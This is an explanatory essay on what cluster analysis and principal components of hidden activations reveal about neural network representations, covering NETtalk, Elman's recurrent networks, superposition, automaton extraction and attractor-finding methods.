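# What clustering and principal components of hidden activations reveal about neural network representations, and whether they are compatible with superposition

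## Activation space, clusters, principal components and the meanings of superposition

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units, and it learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training produces a large set of numbers that lets the network perform the task, but it is hard to tell from them how the network does it. Since the 1980s researchers have tried to find out by recording the activity inside trained networks and looking for structure in the recordings. Much of this work uses cluster analysis, which sorts the recordings into groups, and principal components analysis (PCA), which plots them in two or three dimensions. Many researchers now start from another idea, superposition, in which the activity at any moment is a sum of separate meanings and the network can represent more meanings than it has units.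 It is not obvious that both descriptions can be true of the same network.

### From units to points

A unit holds a single number, its activity level. Units are arranged in an input layer that receives the coded input, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer that gives the answer. Each connection from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next has a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activity level by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. One common function, ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the outputs are mostly right. After that the weights stay fixed, and only the activity levels change from input to input.

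An activation pattern is the list of activity levels of all units in one layer for one input. If the layer has two units, the pattern is a pair of numbers that can be plotted as a point on graph paper. More generally, the pattern for a layer with n units is a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per unit, called activation space (or state space in older writing). Running a thousand inputs through the network gives a cloud of a thousand points in this space.

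According to *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003), nearness in a layer's activation space matters because the next layer receives only this layer's activity levels, multiplied by fixed weights. Two nearby points are therefore similar starting points for later processing, although large weights can still separate them and they may produce different outputs. Shea also notes that after training the points often fall into fairly distinct clusters, and builds a theory of content on that fact.

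### Grouping six points

In this invented example, a hidden layer with two units produces these activations for six inputs: A (1, 1), B (2, 1), C (1, 4), D (10, 2), E (7, 5) and F (9, 5).

Hierarchical clustering starts with each point as its own cluster, merges the two closest clusters, and repeats until a single cluster holds everything. A and B lie a distance of 1 apart, closer than any other pair, so they merge first. From then on the analyst needs a rule for the distance between clusters that hold several points. *Performance Benchmarking and Optimisation of Clustering Algorithms for Local and Non-Local Similarity* (2026) lists the usual ones. Single linkage takes the closest pair of points across the two clusters, complete linkage takes the farthest pair, and average linkage takes the mean over all pairs. With average linkage the six points merge like this:

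| Step | Clusters that merge | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with B | 1.0 |
| 2 | E with F | 2.0 |
| 3 | AB with C | 3.1 |
| 4 | EF with D | 3.7 |
| 5 | ABC with DEF | 7.9 |

A dendrogram shows these joins as a tree, with the height of each join equal to the distance. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) points out that these methods yield no partition until the analyst adds an outside criterion, such as a height at which to cut the tree. A cut anywhere between 3.7 and 7.9 gives the two groups ABC and DEF, while a cut at 3.5 gives the three groups ABC, D and EF.

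In k-means clustering, the analyst fixes the number of groups, k, in advance. The procedure places k centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances from points to their centres or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose k is 2 and the centres start at A and C. B joins A. D is far from both but slightly nearer to A (9.06 against 9.22), so it also joins A, while E and F join C. The centres then move to the means of these groups, about (4.3, 1.3) and (5.7, 4.7). D is now nearer to the second centre and C to the first, so they swap groups. The new groups are ABC and DEF, with centres at about (1.3, 2) and (8.7, 4), and another round changes nothing. The sum of squares has dropped from 84.7 to 17.3. On other data, an unlucky start can lead to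 a poor final grouping, so analysts usually run the procedure from many starts and keep the best result.

### What PCA does with the same points

PCA makes no groups. It looks for the direction along which the points spread out most, then for the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set out the algebra. First subtract the mean, here (5, 3), from every point. Then compute the covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units. For the six points the variances are 17.2 and 3.6 and the covariance is 3.4. The variance along any direction a of length 1 is aᵀSa, and the directions that PCA needs are the solutions of

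Sa = λa.

Each solution a is an eigenvector of S, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along that direction. Here the eigenvalues are 18.0 and 2.8. They add up to 20.8, the total variance of the two units, so the first component accounts for 87 per cent of it. This component runs at about 13 degrees to the first unit's axis. A plot of the six points along this line would show ABC at one end and DEF at the other.

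An eigenvalue does not measure a component's importance. The second component has only 13 per cent of the variance, yet it cleanly separates A, B and D (all below zero) from C, E and F (all above). An analyst who kept only enough components to reach 70 per cent of total variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima describe as common but subjective, would discard that distinction. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, makes the general point that PCA may lose the information a clustering needs, because it maximises variance, which has no relation to clustering.

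### What the analyst decides

Both kinds of picture depend on decisions that the network does not make.

The groups above depend on the choice of distance, which here is ordinary straight-line distance. An analyst who considers the overall strength of a pattern irrelevant could instead compare only the angles between points, measured from the origin. By that measure, B's nearest neighbour is F, about 2.5 degrees away, although the two sit at opposite ends of the first component. Hennig argues that no dataset has a unique true measure of dissimilarity, because the measure has to reflect what the researcher means by "similar".

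Scaling matters just as much. Multiplying the second unit's activity levels by three changes the best two-group k-means solution from ABC and DEF to ABD and CEF, and rotates the first principal component from 13 degrees to about 63. According to *Minkowski distances and standardisation for clustering and classification of high dimensional data* (2019), choices like this help to define the clusters that the method will find. A standard remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation, but this isn't neutral either. A network unit whose activity hardly varies may be idle, or it may matter a great deal because its outgoing weights are large, and the activation patterns alone are not enough to tell which.

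The number of clusters also has to be chosen. For the six points, the smallest possible sum of squares is 104 with one group, 17.3 with two, 8.7 with three, 2.5 with four, and zero when every point is its own group. More groups always fit at least as well. Statisticians have proposed many criteria for picking the best number, and Hennig argues that each criterion defines what "best" means rather than estimating a true number in the data.

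With language data, the analyst must also choose what counts as a point. The same word produces a different activation pattern in each sentence, and the analyst can keep every pattern or average them into one point per word. Averaging smooths out incidental effects of context, but also any content that depends on context. Suppose C and D are both the word "walks", once in "long walks" and once in "she walks". Their average is (5.5, 3), in the empty middle of the plot.

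None of these decisions protects against finding clusters where there are none, because many algorithms return groups whatever the data look like. Hennig gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. Two-group k-means splits the rectangle across the middle, and the border moves only slightly on fresh samples. So a clustering can be highly repeatable even when there is no gap in the data.

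### Storage, coding and superposition

The word "superposition" has had at least three meanings in writing about neural networks, and arguments about clusters go wrong when they switch between them.

Superposed storage concerns the weights. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described memories in which each item is a pattern of activity over the same units. A pattern that is not active exists nowhere in the network, but the network can re-create it from the connection strengths, each of which helps to store many patterns. They used "interference" to mean the harm that storing one item does to the recall of another. This kind of storage does not require the units to carry several items at once, which Hinton and colleagues thought difficult. If "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over the same units, the network can hardly represent both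 together, so their solution was to give each role in a sentence its own group of units.

In superposed coding, one activation pattern, which is a single point in activation space, represents several contents at the same time. Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), made this the essence of distributed representation.

In current research, superposition on its own usually means something narrower, which goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It rests on the notion of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French". On the linear picture each feature has a feature direction in activation space, and the activation pattern h is a weighted sum of these directions:

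h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is its value on the present input, zero if the feature is absent. Superposition is the case in which a layer represents more features in this way than it has dimensions.

A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so under superposition some feature directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, in a different sense from the 1986 one. Reading a feature means projecting the pattern onto that feature's direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as the feature's own value plus cross-talk from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. The paper's smallest planar example has three directions at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first feature is active, with value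 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If all three are equally active, they cancel and produce the same pattern as when none is active, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

Superposition therefore helps only when few features are active together. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that exactly perpendicular directions are scarce, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension, so a wide layer can hold many features with slight overlaps.

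Superposed coding doesn't require interference or more features than dimensions. In a layer with two units, for example, "red" might have the direction (1, 1) and "square" the direction (1, −1). A red square then gives their sum, (2, 0). Half the sum of the two activity levels recovers "red" exactly, and half their difference recovers "square". The pattern represents both features, and neither unit is dedicated to either one, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a simpler version with one unit for each colour and each shape, and calls it composition, as opposed to superposition. Olah regards the two as competing for the same space, because the more freely features combine, the fewer a layer can hold.

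The feature directions in a trained network are unknown, so researchers estimate them, most commonly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct activation patterns. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder that turns each pattern into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the pattern by adding up learned directions in those amounts. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million directions, fewer than 300 directions were active at a time on average.

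### One group, several contents

*SplInterp* (2025) treats k-means as a very restricted autoencoder that replaces each pattern with the centre of its group, and the SAE as a generalisation of k-means. The conflict comes from this restriction, because k-means represents each pattern with one entry from the list, while an SAE uses a sum of several.

If, in the six-point example, A and B are singular nouns, C is a plural noun, D is a singular verb, and E and F are plural verbs, then each pattern encodes both part of speech and grammatical number. Clustering into two groups separates nouns from verbs but misses grammatical number, even though the patterns still encode it. Clustering into four groups gives AB, C, D and EF, one for each combination of the two features. Using one cluster per combination works for two features, but thirty independent yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations,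 far more than the number of inputs available to any analyst.

When a researcher finds clusters in a real network and names them "nouns" and "verbs", the names may be accurate whether or not the clusters are the states the network computes with. The clusters might instead reflect only the feature with the largest variance, in activation patterns that encode much other information at the same time.

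## Cluster analysis and PCA of small trained networks

Researchers began naming the clusters in hidden layers in the late 1980s, when networks had grown too large to understand one unit at a time. The best-known cases are small networks trained on language. Follow-up work showed that some of their cluster structure came from the training text, and some from how the analyst had averaged the activation patterns.

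### NETtalk

NETtalk, the network in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. It read text through a window of seven letters. The 203 input units, 29 for each position, fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The output coded the sound of the middle letter as a combination of features such as voicing and tongue position, with a few units for stress and syllable boundaries. The text then moved through the window by one letter.

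The version Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed chose the right sound 95 per cent of the time on the thousand most common English words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any one input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity, so describing each unit separately would not have explained much. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead averaged the hidden patterns for each letter-sound pair, so that all the patterns for "c" pronounced as "k", for example, became a single point. They then clustered the resulting 79 points in 80-dimensional space hierarchically, using straight-line distance and complete linkage.

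The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Within the vowels, the clusters then depended mainly on the letter, while consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed completely different weights but the same hierarchies apart from some details.

The training targets may have contributed to the main split between vowels and consonants. The output code used a unit for tongue height for almost every vowel and almost no consonant, so the network had to produce different kinds of output for the two groups. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this difference by training a version with one output unit per sound, so that no two sounds had similar targets. It learned from 16,000 words and got 90 per cent of the sounds right in a thousand new words. Rosenberg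 averaged the hidden patterns for each of 48 sounds and clustered the averages by their correlations. Vowels and consonants still separated, with two exceptions.

Below that split, the earlier arrangement was nearly reversed. Vowels now grouped by where in the mouth they are made and then by tongue height, while consonants grouped by letter. For example, the sounds that "t" helps to spell in "test", "thin" and "this" sat together. The change of averaging may be responsible, since using a single point per sound blends all the letters that can spell a vowel. But the output code and the measure of distance had also changed, and the two papers do not separate the effects of these changes. The earlier finding that NETtalk groups its vowels by letter therefore describes one network under one analysis.

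Rosenberg also ran a factor analysis, which starts from principal components and rotates them to make them easier to interpret. Three factors accounted for 68 per cent of the variance among ten vowels. Weighted sums of these factors correlated at 0.96 with textbook values for both tongue position and tongue height.

The network had no information about tongues, but most of this arrangement of vowels was already present in English spelling. Rosenberg checked the dictionary and found that vowels the mouth makes in similar ways have similar spellings. The vowels of "boot" and "book", for instance, are both split about evenly between "o" and "u" spellings. The same analysis, applied to spelling percentages without a network, recovered tongue position with a correlation of 0.95. It recovered height less well (0.79, not statistically significant), and Rosenberg suggested that height depends on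 several letters together.

The network's errors provided a check that did not rely on hidden activations. The network tended to confuse vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants, and it was more likely to confuse vowels with similar articulation. However, it made few errors, and the match between errors and textbook positions fell just short of statistical significance.

### Nouns, verbs and the many occurrences of "boy"

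NETtalk processes each window of letters independently. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) used a simple recurrent network. After each word, the network copies the activity levels of its hidden units into context units, which feed into the hidden layer along with the next word. A hidden pattern therefore depends on both the current word and the words before it.

Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a text. To make the text, he generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, using templates such as "human, verb of eating, food", and ran them together without breaks. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made "cat" more like "mouse" than like "smash". The next word in such a text is never certain, but after six passes through it, the network's outputs were close to the correct proportions for the possible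 next words (an average cosine of 0.916, where 1 is a perfect match).

Elman then froze the weights, recorded the hidden pattern at every word, and averaged the patterns for each word over all its contexts. Clustering the 29 averages produced a tree that divided into verbs and nouns. The verbs split into those that need a direct object, those that can take one, and those that cannot. The nouns split into animates and inanimates, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimates, breakable things and edible things formed separate groups.

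Tony Plate warned Elman that the averaging might produce such a tree by itself. Words of the same category appear in similar contexts, and each hidden pattern depends heavily on context, so the averages for two such words will be similar even in an untrained network. Elman therefore clustered all of the more than 27,000 individual patterns. The tree was too big to print, but according to Elman it had the same upper branches, and no occurrence of any word fell into another word's branch.

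That check is convincing for words but less so for categories. Each word adds the same amounts to the hidden units' totals wherever it occurs, so its occurrences have something in common from the start. Higher up the tree, the algorithm compares whole groups of occurrences, and two nouns with the same typical contexts will tend to have similar groups for the reason Plate gave. Only a comparison with an untrained network could show how much of the upper tree required learning. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, later found clusters in recurrent networks with random weights.

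Another of Elman's tests has the same ambiguity. Elman invented a word, "zog", gave it an input code new to the network, and substituted it for "man" throughout a new set of sentences. Without further training, the average pattern for "zog" took "man"'s place in the tree. Elman compares this to a reader guessing an unfamiliar word's meaning from context. The network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so its position must have come from the contexts. This shows that the hidden layer carries information about which words fit a context, but the pattern for "zog" is also an average over the contexts of "man", which is what Plate was worried about.

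In the full tree's branch for "boy", the occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, which were further arranged by the preceding words. The branch for "girl" had the same internal layout. In Elman's geometric description, the step from one occurrence of "John" to another is the same as the step between the corresponding occurrences of "Mary". If that holds exactly, each pattern is the sum of a part for the word and a part for its position, which is a small example of the sum of features introduced in the previous section.

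### Averaging the same patterns in different ways

In *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chater and Conkey (1992) repeated Elman's task with 150 hidden units and the same kind of grammar, and compared several ways of clustering the results.

They first followed Elman and averaged the hidden patterns by the current word. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs poorly, with some mixing among the subclasses of each. Next they averaged the patterns by the word the network had to predict. This tree was much better, with nouns apart from verbs and the kinds of noun well separated, though the kinds of verb were less distinct. Finally, they clustered the change in the hidden pattern that each word caused, and obtained a tree about as good as the second.

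The first two trees use the same hidden patterns and differ only in how the patterns are grouped before averaging. In the sentence "man eats cookie", the pattern that follows "eats" counts towards "eats" in the first tree and towards "cookie" in the second. Patterns grouped together in one tree can be separated in the other, but both groupings produce recognisable linguistic classes, at least in part. The patterns therefore reflect both the word that has just arrived and the words likely to come next.

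Chater and Conkey then clustered the words without using the network, describing each word by the probabilities of the words that follow it in the text. The resulting tree closely resembled the network's tree for current words, including its faults. They report similar results for the other two measures, each of which has its own counterpart in the statistics of the text. So they rejected the idea of one ideal clustering that every method approximates. They argued that the network had learned several statistics of its training text, and that each way of averaging brings out a different one.

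This explanation of where the categories come from is persuasive. Chater and Conkey's further claim, that the data and not the network limited the quality of the trees, is harder to accept. Elman had obtained a clean tree from current words with nearly the same materials, and his network predicted better, with an error of about 0.05 against their 0.2. They suggest that their choice of one input unit per word may account for the difference in error, but Elman's 1990 paper also describes a code of that kind. The poor tree seems at least as likely to be the result of a less well-trained network.

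Plate's warning also applies to the tree for predicted words. "Cookie" and "bread" follow the same sorts of words, so the hidden activations that precede them will have similar averages in any network where those activations depend on the preceding words at all. So a cleaner tree is not necessarily better evidence about what the network learned.

### Sentences as paths

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) applied PCA to a network trained on harder sentences, some of which had relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Here "feed" has to agree with "boys", although "Mary chases" comes between them. The network had 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items. It failed when trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start, so Elman trained it on four sets of 10,000 sentences, raising the share with relative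 clauses from none to three quarters.

After "boys who Mary chases", the trained network correctly predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys". It did not predict a noun, although "chases" normally needs an object, because "boys" already fills that role. At that point the context units are the network's only link to the earlier words, so the hidden patterns must have preserved whether the first noun was singular or plural across the clause. PCA could help find where in those patterns this information was held.

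Elman ran the training sentences through the frozen network and applied PCA to the hidden patterns. He then ran a few test sentences and plotted the hidden pattern's position along chosen components after each word, showing each sentence as a path through activation space.

The plot for grammatical number shows the second principal component over time for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two paths separate at the first noun and stay apart through "who boys chase", even though those words are the same in both sentences. They come together once the main verb has appeared, because the number of the subject no longer affects what can follow. The second component thus tracks the number of the main subject for as long as the task requires it.

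Another plot shows the paths of three sentences, "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy", with the first component on the horizontal axis and the third on the vertical axis. All three paths begin in the upper right, where subject nouns lie. They separate at the verb, because "walks" cannot take an object, "sees" may take one and "chases" must. The two longer sentences end at a second "boy", which lies below the first because it is the object rather than the subject. The fourth component separates nouns from verbs.

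The plane of the first and eleventh principal components shows how deeply a clause is embedded. A main clause such as "boy chases boy" traces a shape from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traces roughly the same shape, shifted to the left and slightly down, and lies closer to the noun it modifies. A clause inside that clause shifts the shape again. After about three levels, the shift became unreliable, and so did agreement in sentences that depended on it.

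The attributes come together in a single pattern. Take "boys who boys chase chase boy" at the moment after the first "chase". Combining Elman's plots, the pattern should have these values:

| Component | Distinction | Value for this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Number of the main subject | Plural |
| 4 | Noun or verb | Verb |
| 1 and 3 | What kind of object the verb takes | Object required |
| 1 and 11 | Main clause or relative clause | Relative clause |

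Elman read these distinctions from different sentences and did not plot all of them for this one. But every pattern has a value on all 70 components, so the network can be in several of these states at once. If the first word had been "boy", the second component would have a different value while the network processed the same word, "chase".

### Nested classes and crossing attributes

Elman gave two reasons for going beyond cluster trees. The trees show the space of hidden activations only indirectly, and they lose the order in which the network passes through its states. The sentences about boys suggest a third, that trees are an awkward way to show attributes that vary independently.

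A tree is a set of nested classes, so at any height each pattern belongs to one branch. This suits categories that are nested. Only nouns can be animate in Elman's first vocabulary, so placing animacy below the split between nouns and verbs loses no information. Number and clause depth are not nested, because singular and plural subjects can both occur with or without a relative clause. A tree has to divide the patterns by one of these attributes first and then repeat the other division inside each branch. With four independent yes-or-no attributes, the last one appears as eight separate splits, and the tree does not mark them as the same distinction. This had already happened with "boy" and "girl", where the split between sentence-initial and sentence-final occurrences appeared once in each branch and Elman had to compare the branches to notice it.

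Principal components can show such a distinction once, as a single direction across the whole space. Elman's 1991 network is therefore an early and fairly clear case of superposed coding, since it combines number, word class and clause depth in one activation pattern. The activations can still form clusters, because the same set of points can have a gap in one direction and finer variation in others. Elman notes that the difference between nouns and verbs stays categorical along other dimensions, even where the plot of clause depth mixes it with position in the sentence.

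The principal components do not match the network's features one to one. The first component is used in the plots of both verb type and clause depth, and showing verb type takes two components. A feature's direction may lie between the perpendicular axes of PCA. As in the six-point example, keeping only the largest components would have lost information. The first three leave out the fourth, which separates nouns from verbs, and the eleventh, which helped to show clause depth.

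This network also provides no evidence of superposition in the current, narrower sense. Elman identified only a handful of attributes in a layer of 70 units, so each could have had its own perpendicular direction. PCA could not have revealed more features than dimensions, because 70 units yield at most 70 components.

### What a description can establish

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argued that cluster analyses like Elman's reveal much more about the text than about the network. As evidence, Thornton cited work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater on messages from electronic discussion groups. Without using a neural network, they counted the words that occurred one or two places before and after each common word, then clustered the common words by these counts. The groups matched familiar grammatical and semantic categories, in some cases better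 than Elman's had.

Together with Rosenberg's spelling counts and Chater and Conkey's probability tree, this is strong evidence that the categories were already in the data, so a tidy tree is weak evidence of anything special about a network. But Thornton's conclusion goes too far. A statistic can exist in a text without a hidden layer carrying it, and a hidden layer may also carry information that the task does not require. Two studies found such extra information, which word counts alone would not have revealed. In Elman's 1991 network, successive relative clauses at the end of a sentence had different patterns, although the network could have predicted just as well by treating each one as a repetition of the last. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) found that a network trained on a finite-state grammar formed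 clusters of hidden patterns, which others have read as the states of an automaton, and that the patterns also carried information about the path that had led to each state.

Elman's choice of what to plot is another weakness. Seventy components give 2,415 possible planes, and Elman looked through various dimensions before settling on those that showed the distinctions of interest. Each plot shows only a few short sentences, so some plane may separate them by luck. Elman says that the pattern for relative clauses appeared in all sentences of the same grammatical form, so luck is unlikely to explain that plot. However, he doesn't report how often the second component separates singular from plural subjects across the whole test set.

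The network may not use a distinction even if it holds for every sentence, since the output weights may ignore it. Some researchers also damaged their networks to see what changed. Bullinaria, in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, applied cluster analysis, PCA and two related methods to a single network and studied how damage altered its representations, as a model of acquired reading disorders. But general damage disturbs many things at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the network uses a particular distinction.

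For grammatical number, Elman's evidence is stronger than most, because the network's correct predictions show that the hidden layer must retain some information about the first noun. But the output may not depend on the second component, since the same information could be present along several others. A direct test, which Elman did not try, would move the hidden pattern that follows "boy who boys chase" along the second component to the value for a plural subject, and check whether the predicted verb changes from "chases" to "chase".

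## Whether clusters mark stable states

Researchers who found clusters in recurrent networks soon began to treat them as states that the network moves between. This reading conflates clusters with attractors and stable regions. A cluster is a dense group of recorded points. An attractor is an activation pattern that a recurrent network's own dynamics return to after a small disturbance. A stable region is a part of activation space where small changes leave the network's output nearly unchanged. Each can occur without the others, and each needs its own test.

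### A cluster that is not an attractor

A hypothetical recurrent network has a single unit, which keeps a quarter of its previous activity at each step and adds 0.75 if a tone sounds. If the tone sounds at random on about half the steps, the unit's activity falls between 0 and 0.25 after silence and between 0.75 and 1 after a tone. Standard clustering methods would find these two groups.

In silence, however, activity does not stay in the upper cluster. A level of 0.9 drops to 0.225, then to 0.056, then to 0.014, and every other starting level also decays toward 0. So the network's only attractor in silence is at 0, and points lie in the upper cluster only because a tone has just sounded. If the tone sounds at every step, the only attractor is at 1. A network's attractors therefore depend on its input. Recorded points also need not gather near an attractor. If the tone sounded almost all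 the time, hardly any points would lie near 0, although 0 would still be the attractor in silence.

Stable regions can also exist without clusters. Suppose an output unit stays at zero until a hidden unit's activity passes 5, and the recorded activity levels are spread evenly from 0 to 10. These levels form no clusters, yet every level below 5 gives the same output.

A feedforward network such as NETtalk has no attractors in this sense, because activity passes through each layer once and nothing returns a slightly altered pattern to its original state. NETtalk's vowel cluster may lie in a stable region, but that depends on the output weights, which aren't used to compute a dendrogram.

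The distinction matters for a theory of consciousness by the philosophers O'Brien and Opie. In *A Connectionist Theory of Phenomenal Experience* (1999), they identified conscious experience with stable activation patterns in the brain's networks. By "stable" they meant that a network has settled and its units hold a steady level of activity. A plot of many patterns, each recorded at a single moment, cannot show whether any of them is stable, because stability depends on how a pattern behaves over time.

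### Clusters as states of an automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, asked how closely a simple recurrent network comes to being one. They used a small grammar from the psychologist Arthur Reber, which produces strings such as TXS and PTVV by moving between nodes and emitting a letter at each move. The same letter can lead to different nodes, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next one.

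A network with three hidden units learned the task from 60,000 strings. It accepted all of 20,000 grammatical test strings, meaning that it predicted each successive letter with an activity above 0.3. Of 130,000 strings of random letters, it accepted the 260 that were grammatical and rejected the rest. Its hidden patterns clustered by the grammar's nodes. The patterns for strings ending in V and strings ending in S were in the same cluster if both strings had reached the final node, where the string has to end. At each step the context units therefore supplied the current node, and the next letter determined the new one, much as in an automaton.

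The match between clusters and nodes depended on the size of the hidden layer. A network with 15 hidden units recognised the grammar just as well, but only two of the five nodes had a single cluster each. The patterns for each of the other three split into several clusters according to the move that led to the node. So a network can behave exactly like an automaton without having one cluster per state.

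Differences between hidden activations at the same grammar node can also affect the output. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained another 15-unit network on only 21 strings, none longer than eight letters. After TSSXXV, it predicted P and V about equally (0.54 and 0.48). After TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer, it predicted V at 0.97 and P at 0.02, because the ending that starts with P would exceed eight letters. Both strings lead to the same node, but merging them into one state would lose a distinction the network uses. This is why they called such networks graded state machines.

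In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues converted clusters into an explicit automaton. They replaced the words of a school reader with ten word categories, trained a network with nine hidden units to predict the next category, and ran k-means on its 642 hidden patterns. They treated each cluster as a state and tabulated which cluster followed which for each input. Where the same state and input led to several clusters, they kept only the most frequent one.

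That step discards evidence against the automaton, since in a real one the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The researchers also chose the number of states. They built ten automata, and the share of correct predictions rose from 43 per cent with 6 states to 60 per cent with 18, then levelled off. The network had learned 69 per cent of the text, so even the best automaton left out something the network was using.

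### Kolen's objections

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can return an automaton even from a network that contains nothing like one. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input, but clustering only checks whether two patterns are close together now.

To show the difference, Kolen built a network of three recurrent units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit, and started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, some points gave A and others gave B. By the fiftieth, the points had spread over the whole range of activation patterns that the network produces. Any clustering would group the thousand starting points together, although they lead to different outputs, and smaller clusters would only delay the split.

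Kolen's other example concerns where the observer draws the borders between states. A dot moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is in the left or the right half. The record consists of runs of "r" followed by runs of "l" of nearly equal length. Together, the records for all speeds form a language that no finite automaton can describe, because matching runs of any length requires counting without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, describing the records requires an even more powerful kind of grammar. The dot moves in the same way in both cases, so the added complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

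Kolen found clusters in networks with random weights because each input symbol moves all possible states into a smaller part of the space, as each step did in the example with the tone. Once those parts no longer overlap, the patterns cluster by the latest symbol, and within each cluster by the symbol before it. Kolen ran a random two-unit network on all Reber strings of up to eight letters and obtained clusters that followed the last two letters. In Reber's grammar the last two letters determine the node, so the small clusters corresponded to nodes before any learning. Training would only need to adjust the output weights so that each cluster gives the right predictions.

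This undermines clusters as evidence of learning, but it does not fully explain the three-unit network's clusters. In Kolen's tree, strings ending in XS sit beside those ending in TS and SS, which have reached a different node, but the trained three-unit network grouped them with strings ending in VV, which had reached the same node. Training had therefore brought together patterns that had different recent letters but the same continuation. The 15-unit network, whose clusters split by the preceding move, fits Kolen's account better.

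Later extraction methods have had more success. State merging, a technique from research on learning grammars, starts with many separate states and joins those that appear equivalent. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used it to obtain faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages. However, an automaton can reproduce what a network does without describing how the network does it. According to Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, recurrent networks can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions of activation space, but they can also learn languages that no finite automaton can recognize. For those languages, they rely more on how activations move than on where they settle.

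### Finding attractors directly

An analyst who knows a recurrent network's weights can look for attractors without clustering anything. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, treat the network as a system whose state x changes at the rate F(x). A fixed point is a state where F(x) is zero, so that the network stays put. The search has four steps:

1. Record states that the network passes through during its task, and use them as starting points.
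2. From each one, adjust the state, leaving the weights alone, so as to lower q(x) = ½|F(x)|². This quantity is half the squared speed, and it is zero only at a fixed point.
3. Keep the states where q reaches zero. States where it reaches a very small minimum are also useful, because the network moves slowly there.
4. Near each fixed point x\*, approximate the effect of a small displacement δ by F′(x\*)δ, where F′ is the matrix of partial derivatives. If all the eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, every small displacement dies away and the point is an attractor. If any has a positive real part, displacements in some direction grow.

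Their two-dimensional example has the equations ẋ₁ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁/2 − x₂, where the dot means rate of change. Both rates are zero at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). At the first two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. At (0, 0) they are about 0.37 and −1.37, so this point is a saddle, which draws the state in along one direction and sends it away along another. Running the system would show the two attractors but not the saddle, because almost every path eventually leaves it.

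Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally gave a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. The search started from 600 recorded states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three signs. Most of the others were saddles with one unstable direction.

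To check that the network uses the saddles, they took one transition between memories and raised the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. The network's path came steadily closer to a saddle, then crossed over to the new attractor. It is correct to read the groups as states here, because the network comes to rest at one of eight patterns between pulses.

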